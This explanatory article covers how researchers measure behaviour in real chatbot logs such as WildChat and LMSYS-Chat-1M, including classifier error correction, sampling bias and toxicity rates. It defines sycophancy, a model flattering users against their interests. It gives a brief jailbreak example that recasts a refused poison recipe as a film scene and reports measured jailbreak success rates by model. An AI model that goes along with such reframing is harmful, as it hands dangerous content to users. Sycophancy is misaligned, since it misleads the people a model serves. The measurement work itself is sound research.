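# What Large Logs of Real Chatbot Conversations Reveal About Alignment Priorities

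## What a chat log is and how researchers count what is in it

A conversation log is the stored text of a real exchange between a person and a chatbot, often with the time, the model's name and a rough location attached. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. Since 2023 researchers and companies have analysed millions of these logs, mostly to learn what people use chatbots for. The logs can also help show whether AI safety researchers study the things people do with chatbots.

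Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Safety research also covers deliberate misuse and accidental harm to users. Studies of logs constantly use a few terms from this research. Sycophancy means that a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, it might praise a business plan that loses money on every sale. Emotional reliance is use of a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may displace other people or support, as when a widower stops taking his sister's calls because he spends every evening with the chatbot. In agentic use, the model carries out many steps with tools, as when a programmer reports a bug and the model opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce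 what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who has been refused a recipe for poison might request a film scene in which a chemist reads one aloud.

Researchers get chat logs in three ways. Public datasets, of which WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the best known, hold conversations from people who agreed to share them when they used a free chatbot site. Company records are much larger and closer to everyday use, but outsiders normally see only the totals a company chooses to publish. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Some users also export their own chat history and give it to researchers, sometimes because they believe the chatbot harmed them.

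### From conversations to a percentage

Nobody can read a million conversations, so studies of all three kinds of log rely on roughly the same procedure. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations is a well-documented example. It began with a random sample of about 4.46 million conversations from 13 days of traffic on Claude's free and Pro plans (Anthropic, *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"*, 2025).

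The next step is to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details. Publishers of public datasets try to do this before release. For its study, Anthropic prompted the labelling model to leave such details out of its answers.

Researchers then label the conversations. They often use a moderation classifier, a program that flags sexual, violent or hateful text. For anything subtler they use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label conversations in place of a human reader. Anthropic gave its judge a transcript and a yes-or-no question, such as whether Claude pushed back against something the user said or asked for.

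Researchers check these labels against human ones. Anthropic ran two pilots on WildChat and rewrote its definitions until the judge and the human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. For example, it merged "psychotherapy" and "counseling" because they overlapped so much. Three raters then labelled 11 more conversations, settled their disagreements, and labelled 100 independently. The judge agreed with them 94% of the time on whether a conversation was just a request for written content, 90% on whether Claude pushed back, and 84% on the type of emotional conversation.

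Agreement with humans is a reasonable check on a judge for common categories but a poor one for rare behaviour. If something happens in one conversation in a hundred, a judge that always answers "no" will agree with the humans 99% of the time and never find a case. Researchers can avoid this problem by separately measuring sensitivity, the share of conversations with the behaviour that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of conversations without it that the judge does not flag. They can then report the behaviour's prevalence (the share of conversations, turns or users in which it occurs) and say how far to trust that figure.

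### How Clio sorts private conversations

With fixed questions, researchers find only what they thought to ask about. Company logs also raise a privacy problem, because users put medical, financial and business secrets into them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to deal with both problems. The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

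Clio first extracts attributes called facets from each conversation. Some facets are counts, such as the number of turns. Others are short summaries written by a language model, for example of what the user asked for. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings into clusters, often thousands of them. A larger language model gives each cluster a title and a short description, then arranges the clusters under broader headings. An analyst can start at a heading such as writing assistance and work down to a cluster about dark comedy scripts, seeing how many conversations each group contains.

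In research runs, the analyst never sees the conversations. The prompts tell the models to leave private details out of the summaries and cluster descriptions. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final model check removes any description that still reveals private details. These safeguards are heuristic and do not formally guarantee privacy, a weakness that Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) examine in *CLIOPATRA*. In safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size thresholds and the final check, can trace results to individual accounts, and allows a few authorised staff to read conversations that its systems have flagged.

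To test how accurately Clio sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial ones on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The researchers also reviewed 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

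All of this concerns the topics of conversations, which are easier to judge than a model's behavior or a user's feelings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for those harder questions. Clio's open-ended clusters are useful for discovering problems, but the appendix advises against using them to measure how common a harm is. If the prompt asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will supply one, however small, and ordinary agreement with a user can end up in a cluster titled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories, and using clusters to show what each category contains.

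### Turns, conversations and users

A percentage also depends on what the researcher counts. A turn is one user message together with the chatbot's reply. If 1,000 users each have ten conversations of five turns, and 50 of those users have one worrying turn each, that is 0.1% of turns, 0.5% of conversations and 5% of users. If the 50 worrying conversations all came from five users instead, the share of conversations would still be 0.5%, but the share of users would fall to 0.5%. A general change to the model might make sense in the first case, and help for a handful of people in the second.

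Real figures also differ depending on whether researchers count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it estimated 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The post's suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are not comparable because the first counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The time window matters too, since a count of users over a year would include everyone who showed signs in just one week.

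Long conversations can bias these counts. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran a 28-day trial in which they marked a whole conversation as showing an emotional cue if any one message did. They note that this rule can produce false positives in long chats. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and about 39% of fifty-message ones. A study could then report that long conversations are more emotional even if they are not.

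Heavy users can also distort a count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of these users, 530 supplied 78% of the classified conversations. Treating each conversation as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are, so the study computes its margins of error by redrawing users at random 5,000 times, each with all of their conversations. Random samples from a very large service suffer less from this problem. Anthropic's 2025 study found at most 1.15 conversations per user in any of its main emotional categories.

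### Correcting for a classifier's errors

Even with the right unit, the share of conversations that a judge flags differs from the true share. It contains the real cases that the judge caught plus the ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

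*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening, where the same problem arises.

Take a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, which sounds respectable. In a million conversations the judge would produce these counts:

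| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 1.08% of conversations, almost eleven times the true share of 0.1%, and about 93% of its flags are false. Applying the formula to the 1.08% recovers the true share. OpenAI illustrates the problem of false flags with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

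*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates how often rare behaviours occur and underestimates how often common ones do. For the judge in the table, the change from over- to underestimating comes at a frequency of about 4.8%. Most of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are much rarer than that, so such a judge's raw counts of them will usually be too high.

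The correction is least reliable for rare behaviours, where researchers need it most. Suppose the judge's true specificity is 99%, but a check against human labels puts it at 99.1%. The corrected share rises from 0.1% to about 0.23%. If the check gives 98.9%, the corrected share falls below zero. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take around 38,000 human-labelled conversations without the behaviour, far more than a validation set of a hundred or so provides. Where privacy rules allow it, people can instead read a sample of the flagged conversations and throw out the false alarms, which takes less work but doesn't find the cases the judge missed.

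The correction is less reliable when the judge is inaccurate. As sensitivity and specificity fall, the formula's denominator shrinks, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its margin of error can widen sharply. The judge's error rates must also refer to the same unit as the share being estimated. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor customer-transaction agents, illustrates the correction with a judge that detects only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It treats the result as an order of magnitude only, because the formula needs the fraction of defective turns the judge catches, not the fraction of defect kinds.

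The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the logs as in the sample that humans checked, which is hard to test on private logs. The behaviour can be more common in the sample than in the logs, so researchers can add extra examples of rare behaviour, but the logs must not be harder for the judge to classify. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to peer reviews of scientific papers, calls a similar assumption plausible but untested. For chat logs, some evidence already counts against it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, before the company ran the questions on Claude's private traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced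 misleading categories on Claude, and the errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations.

### When the count is zero

When a search finds no cases of a behaviour, researchers can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. So a researcher who reads 1,000 random conversations and finds no cases can say, with 95% confidence, that the true share is below about 0.3%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, up to about 300,000 a day could still contain the behaviour.

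Very small counts need similar caution. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. If that percentage is of all 250,000, it amounts to about five requests. A sample of that size could easily contain five by chance if the long-run average were anywhere from about two to twelve.

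The rule of three also assumes that whoever checks the logs would recognise a case. If a judge catches only one case in five and raises no false alarms, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 15/*n*, and if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, no limit can be given. In one dataset in *Catching One in Five*, the automated check reported no defects, and the correction could recover nothing from a count of zero. Clio can also miss behaviours because its privacy thresholds delete small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues therefore write that it cannot prove a behaviour absent and is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

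## Who the public logs represent

A percentage from a chat log describes only the people whose conversations are in it. Outside researchers mostly work with a few public collections, none of which is a random sample of chatbot users. Each holds the conversations of people who visited a particular website, posted a link to a chat or joined a research panel.

### Two free chatbot sites

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a demo of the researchers' own model, Vicuna, and from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice side by side, or put a question to two anonymous models picked at random. The site was free and needed no registration, and visitors consented to the release of their conversations by accepting its terms of use. The researchers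 regularly published rankings of the models to keep people coming back.

The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses and involved 25 models. One version of Vicuna accounts for 490,712 conversations, nearly half the total, and GPT-4 for only 7,304. The log therefore mostly shows what people typed to a fairly weak model in mid-2023. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because other models can generate new answers to them. That works for opening messages but less well for later ones, which depend on the original model's replies.

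*WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users needed no account, but they had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their choice before typing anything. About 76% of the conversations used GPT-3.5, partly because the researchers suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 to save money.

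Zhao and colleagues compared the two collections, measuring prompts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, first release |
|---|---|---|
| Collection period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.02 | 2.54 |
| Average user prompt, in tokens | 70 | 296 |
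| Turns in English | 78% | 53% |
| Turns in Chinese | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Turns in Russian | 2.8% | 11.6% |

WildChat's prompts are longer on average mainly because some are extremely long. Most conversations in both collections are short. About 59% of WildChat's conversations have a single turn and only 3.7% have more than ten, so it contains few of the long exchanges in which a user might come to depend on a chatbot.

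Based on IP addresses, 21.6% of WildChat's users were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so WildChat's free site, which required no account, probably attracted people there who could not easily use ChatGPT otherwise. The country mix can affect the results. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, 23.8 percentage points more than in its global comparison set.

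The two sites also attracted different tasks. Zheng and colleagues grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and found that most concerned coding and software. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, Zhao and colleagues put 6.7% under coding and 61.9% under the very broad category "assisting or creative writing". Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman of the Washington Post sorted 458 WildChat queries into different categories and found that 21% were creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework help, 15% work and 7% coding (summarised in Willison, 2024).

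WildChat-4.8M extends the WildChat collection to July 2025. Despite its name, the public release holds 3,199,860 conversations, all classed as non-toxic, according to *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026). A count of harmful requests in this release will therefore be too low. The *Index* studies work, and its filter kept 789,768 conversations as relevant to a job.

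### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with private conversations from Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. They used conversations from the English-language interface between January and September 2024, and excluded anyone who appeared in the first three months so that most of the remaining users would be new. They drew one sample to represent overall traffic, taking about 1,000 conversations a day for a total of 175,061. For a second sample, they followed 11,905 people through 812,650 conversations. To include enough heavy users, they picked about 250 people for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more.

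The researchers divided users into low activity (1–10 active days), middle activity (11–25) and high activity (26 or more). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact, and one of thirty subjects. They then did the same for WildChat, treating each IP address as a user.

The more active Copilot users wrote more complex messages and did more programming and professional writing. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, so they had not learned these habits over time. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex over the study. The change across the whole population was about three times larger, mostly because later arrivals used Copilot differently from earlier ones. An old log can therefore become unrepresentative even if the people in it keep the same habits.

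In WildChat, even the least active users look more like Copilot's heavy users than its light ones. These are the shares of conversations on some of the subjects where the two services differ:

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
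| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Among low-activity users, programming is almost three times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, and creative writing is six times as common. Everyday subjects such as travel and home repairs are much rarer in WildChat.

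Hicke and Tomlinson summarise the overall gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each subject on two services, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the divergence is

*D* = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)

Each sum measures how poorly the average matches one service's subject shares. *D* is zero if the two services have identical shares, and largest if they have no subject in common. The subject shares in the paper suggest that the published figures are square roots of *D*, which can range from 0 to about 0.83.

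WildChat is closer to Copilot's high-activity users than to its low-activity users, both in the subjects of conversations (a distance of 0.19 versus 0.28) and in their purposes (0.26 versus 0.34). For comparison, suppose one service's conversations were half about code and half about cooking. A second service with the same two subjects would be 0.19 away from it if about 76% of its conversations were about code, and 0.28 away if about 86% were.

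Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat overrepresents "power users", probably because it recruited through Hugging Face, and that it doesn't represent typical chatbot use. The evidence that WildChat differs from Copilot is strong, but Copilot may not be typical either. People used Copilot heavily for search because it belongs to a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the study and 49% at the end, compared with 32% and 17% in WildChat. Some of the gap may therefore be due to Copilot's connection to search, and a comparison with ChatGPT or Claude could give a different result.

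Anthropic describes public datasets as skewed toward casual use, while Hicke and Tomlinson find WildChat skewed toward programming and writing. Both could be right if they are making different comparisons, since people use Claude for coding even more than they do most other chatbots.

### Automated traffic and IP addresses

Another problem with WildChat-4.8M is that programs sent much of its traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the dataset share its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the dataset. The most common one, used in 200,698 conversations, tells the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for Blockman Go, a gaming platform. Others tell it to sort job advertisements, tidy up lists of ingredients or write practice questions in Vietnamese.

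A few programs like these can badly distort a count. The Zexy template alone makes up 6.3% of the release. If a classifier labelled those conversations as companionship, readers could mistake the output of one automated chat character for a widespread human habit.

Most of the common templates arrived in huge bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after that point. The most recent eleven months of the dataset are therefore the least trustworthy. Removing only the templates would not have been enough, because although this shrinks the bursts by more than half, the remaining traffic still contains an implausible number of conversations and users. The strict definition of a template also probably misses other automated use.

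IP addresses are also a poor substitute for users. Someone who switches from home internet to mobile data gets a new address, while everyone in an office may share one. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. They removed only 3,099 addresses, but these had supplied about 677,000 conversations, over a fifth of the release.

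The remaining 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each, compared with about five in the first WildChat release. A "user" in WildChat-4.8M therefore often has only one conversation, so the dataset is of little use for estimating what share of people do something or whether the same person keeps returning with the same problem. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that this may partly explain why light and heavy users look so similar in WildChat. It does not affect their comparison of the two services as a whole, which does not depend on who sent each conversation.

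### Conversations that people posted online

Users of WildChat knew that researchers were collecting what they typed. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *SHARECHAT* that people who know this may behave differently, usually in ways that make them look better. Their dataset, ShareChat, uses conversations that people had already made public. Most chatbots let users create a link to a conversation, and the researchers searched web archives, mainly the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, for these links.

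ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. About 72% came from ChatGPT, and the rest came from Perplexity (an AI search service), xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and Claude, which accounted for 946. The conversations average 4.62 turns, about twice as many as those in the older collections. ShareChat also keeps features that the older datasets lack, such as the sources a chatbot cited and any reasoning it displayed. Averaged across the five services, 39.6% of requests were for information, 12.4% for technical help, 10.1% for help with writing and 8.1% for self-expression.

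People who post a conversation afterwards weren't being watched while they typed, but they tend to choose conversations that went well or badly enough to show others. Somebody might post a chatbot's absurd legal advice, but is much less likely to post a long conversation about their own divorce. A conversation is also included only if the archive saved its link, which favours those posted where many people could see them.

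It is also unclear how much being watched changed what WildChat's users typed. WildChat contains more toxic text than ShareChat, the opposite of what we would expect if its users had been trying to look respectable. Perhaps they felt anonymous because they didn't have to create an account, even though they had agreed to publication.

*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat into a larger collection and adds new conversations every week. On 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine services. Its maintainers date 104,778 of them to 2026, but some may be older, because the maintainers use the collection date when they don't know the date of the conversation. It is still more current than WildChat, which stops in July 2025. About 31% of sharetrawl's links came from ShareChat's list, and the maintainers find the rest through web archives, code repositories, forums, social media and public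 WeChat articles. They approve access by hand and delete conversations on request.

Sharetrawl's documentation warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", and that the mix of services depends on which links are easy to find. Grok supplies 33% of sharetrawl's conversations but 10% of ShareChat's. This difference affects the measured rate of harmful use, because an LLM judge flagged 10.4% of sharetrawl's Grok conversations as harmful and 4.1% of its ChatGPT ones. Sharetrawl's overall rate is 6.15%, but it would be about 4.5% if the dataset had ShareChat's mix of services and the rate for each service stayed the same. An apparent rise in harmful use could therefore just mean that the maintainers had found more Grok links.

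Comparing different kinds of log is harder still. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses ShareChat alongside WildChat-4.8M, warns that differences between the two datasets also reflect country, model version and collection method.

### Histories from recruited users

Researchers can also ask people for their chat histories, so they know which person each history belongs to. Karnam and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, argue that datasets like WildChat contain too little from each user to show much about how a person's use changes over time. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, whom the company Measure Protocol recruited and paid. These people sent more than 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025, an average of about 420 each.

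Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has a much larger panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Health is the most common of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation about it. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, health made up about 5–6% of WildChat conversations. The two studies used different classifiers and cover different years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that WildChat may underrepresent personal questions. The Rutgers project publishes only totals, so outsiders cannot read the conversations to check.

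These panels have their own biases. People who will sell or give away a year of conversations may be less private than average or have less to hide. If they know from the start that researchers will read what they type, the problem that Yan and colleagues raise also applies to them. Donors may also leave things out.

The last problem is clearest with companion chatbots, which people use for company or romance. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 transcripts that users of two such services, Replika and Character.AI, selected and gave to researchers. Excluding very short conversations and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity left 145 transcripts. The 47 from Replika averaged 564 turns, but half had about 30 or fewer, so a few very long transcripts supplied most of the text. Such a collection can show in detail how a companion chatbot responds to a vulnerable user, but not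 how many of its users are vulnerable.

### People who decline to share

All of these collections miss people who choose not to take part. WildChat recorded nothing from visitors who left at the consent screen, and ShareChat has nothing from people who never post a link. Many of them probably have good reasons to keep their conversations private. An employee may be handling confidential documents, and someone asking about an illness or a violent partner has more to lose from publication than someone asking for a poem.

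The size of the resulting error depends on how many people refuse and how different they are:

true share = (fraction who agree × share among them) + (fraction who refuse × share among them)

Suppose that 10% of users agree to share their conversations, and that 1% of those who agree rely on a chatbot emotionally, compared with 3% of those who refuse. The rate in the log would be 1%, while the rate among all users would be 2.8%. Collecting ten times as many conversations in the same way would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

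Researchers can correct for differences they can measure. If a log contains too many programmers, researchers can give each programmer's conversations less weight. But this works only if the programmers in the log resemble other programmers and the researchers know how common programmers are among all users. For most chatbots, only the company that runs the chatbot has that information.

### The AI Observatory

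The AI Observatory is an attempt to check the companies' figures independently. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of the MIT Media Lab, lead the project. According to Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, they and their colleagues combined seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The combined dataset contains 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns, from 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Reuel told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate what companies publish about how people use their products.

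The Observatory is far smaller than WildChat, but its variety matters more here, because a pattern that appears in all seven datasets is less likely to come from how one of them recruited its users. Pooling cannot correct a bias that all seven share, such as the absence of people who refused consent. Any overall percentage also depends on how many conversations each dataset happened to contribute.

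The project is more informative about how companies choose what to count. When the researchers applied Anthropic's filter for work-related use to their own collection, it removed 48% of the traffic as non-work. Such a filter makes sense in a study of jobs, but the remaining conversations don't represent all AI use. The filter probably removes most conversations about loneliness, family quarrels and health.

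## Harmful requests in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

About one in twenty conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contains something that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged. The API is a moderation classifier that scores each message for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. Zheng and colleagues ran it on every message and counted a conversation if the API flagged anything in it, whether the user or the model had written it. That gave 54,427 of the million conversations:

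| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can fall into several categories.

The true number is probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that the API had missed when they read through samples. They built a test set of 110 messages, mostly harmful ones the API had missed, and ran OpenAI's next version of the classifier on it. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, the test shows that the API misses some harmful messages but not how many it misses across the whole log.

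### Why the rate depends on the model

The share of flagged conversations varies widely between the models on the site. These figures come from the counts that Zheng and colleagues give for seven of the 25 models:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
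| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Vicuna-33B accounted for 3% of the conversations in the log but at least 13% of the flagged ones. If the site had never offered it and all other conversations had stayed the same, the overall share of flagged conversations would have been noticeably lower.

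Zheng and colleagues call a conversation a jailbreak "attempt" if a user message was flagged and a "success" if a reply was flagged. These labels overstate the amount of jailbreaking, because Vicuna had little safety training, and a user who asked it for an erotic story and got one had not necessarily tricked it.

The differences could arise because some models provoke bad behaviour or attract users who already intend it. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, tried to separate these explanations using the log's 777,453 English conversations. They measured how often the Moderation API flagged messages for harassment or hate, and compared opening messages, which users wrote before the model had replied, with later ones. The rate for opening messages was about 36 times higher for the worst-affected model than for the least affected,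 and still 15 times higher after they removed duplicate openings. For later messages, the gap was only about sevenfold.

So most of the variation comes from who uses each model, or from what people choose to try on it. The log can't separate these two causes because it doesn't record whether a user picked the model or the site assigned it at random. Zeng and colleagues also studied harassment, whereas Vicuna-33B's flagged replies were sexual in 6,279 of 6,721 conversations. The same explanation seems likely to apply, since word would have spread that this model wrote what others refused to, but nobody has tested it.

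Researchers can compare the models themselves only by giving them the same prompts, as Zheng and colleagues did with 50 jailbreak conversations from the log. The API flagged 16% of replies from Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% from Claude 2, 34% from both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, 66% from a newer Vicuna-13B and 74% from Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore look equally vulnerable, although GPT-4's users sent flagged messages about twice as often as GPT-3.5-Turbo's users did.

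### Two classifiers, four toxicity rates

Zhao and colleagues checked WildChat with both the Moderation API and Detoxify, a multilingual classifier that scores text for seven kinds of toxicity. They counted users' messages and the chatbot's replies separately. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages. Both flagged 3.73%, the API alone flagged about 2.3%, and Detoxify alone flagged about 4.4%. In total, the API flagged 6.05%, which implies about 8.1% for Detoxify.

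A researcher could therefore use the same text to report that 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% of what WildChat's users typed was toxic. Zhao and colleagues also used a low cutoff, counting a message as toxic if its Detoxify score was above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher cutoff would have produced a lower rate.

The true share of harmful requests could be lower than the share flagged by both classifiers, because both can wrongly flag the same text, such as a murder scene in a novel. It could also be higher than the share flagged by either, because both can miss a politely worded request for something dangerous. Researchers should at least name the classifier and cutoff they used and state whether they counted messages or conversations.

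Comparisons of the two logs can badly mislead if they ignore how each rate was measured. In the first WildChat release, at least one of two classifiers flagged content in 19% of conversations. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is 5.4%, which makes WildChat look about 3.5 times as toxic, but that figure comes from only one classifier. The Moderation API alone flags 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues quote both of these rates and report 2.9% for ShareChat's publicly posted conversations.

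Sexual content accounts for most of the remaining twofold gap. Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51% of the WildChat user turns that the API flagged were sexual, so it flagged only about 0.7% of all user turns for other reasons alone. Zeng and colleagues report that the API flagged 3.65% of user turns in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M and marked 2.58% as sexual, which leaves about 1.1%. This non-sexual rate is slightly higher in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat, but the difference is small and the two teams may have used different versions of the API, so it is weak evidence that the datasets really differ.

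Human labels avoid some of these problems. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled a sample of English conversations from the Vicuna demo. They labelled only the first exchange in each one, so their labels can't show how often a conversation starts innocently and then turns harmful.

### The conversations removed from WildChat-4.8M

WildChat's publishers remove flagged conversations from the open version of the dataset. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which uses WildChat to train simulated users, reports that they removed 1.54 million conversations from WildChat-4.8M as toxic and kept 3.20 million. They therefore classed about 32% of the original 4.74 million as toxic.

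This is much higher than the first release's 19%. WildChat-4.8M includes most of the first release, so the share among the newer conversations must be even higher, at around 36%.

The automated traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson found may explain much of the increase. The newer conversations are also more repetitive. The simulation study dropped any English conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the dataset. This removed 36% of the English conversations from the first release and 76% of those new in WildChat-4.8M.

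If programs also sent sexual or violent prompts in bulk, four as busy as the one behind the Zexy character would be enough to produce the whole increase in the toxic share, assuming the classifiers flagged all their prompts.

This is still a guess, because Hicke and Tomlinson worked only with the open version, from which the publishers had already removed the toxic conversations. A newer version of the Moderation API might have flagged more text, or the site might have become better known as a place to write erotica without an account. Finding out would require counting templates among the 1.54 million removed conversations. Until then, the 32% should not be quoted as the share of chatbot use that is toxic, or as evidence that people's behaviour got worse.

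### Sexual content and fiction

Much of what the classifiers flag is fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to label the 573,453 English conversations in the first WildChat release by whether the user was asking for fiction, including roleplay and fan fiction, and whether the content was sexually explicit. They gave the model up to three exchanges from each conversation, then compared its labels with the dataset's own toxicity flags.

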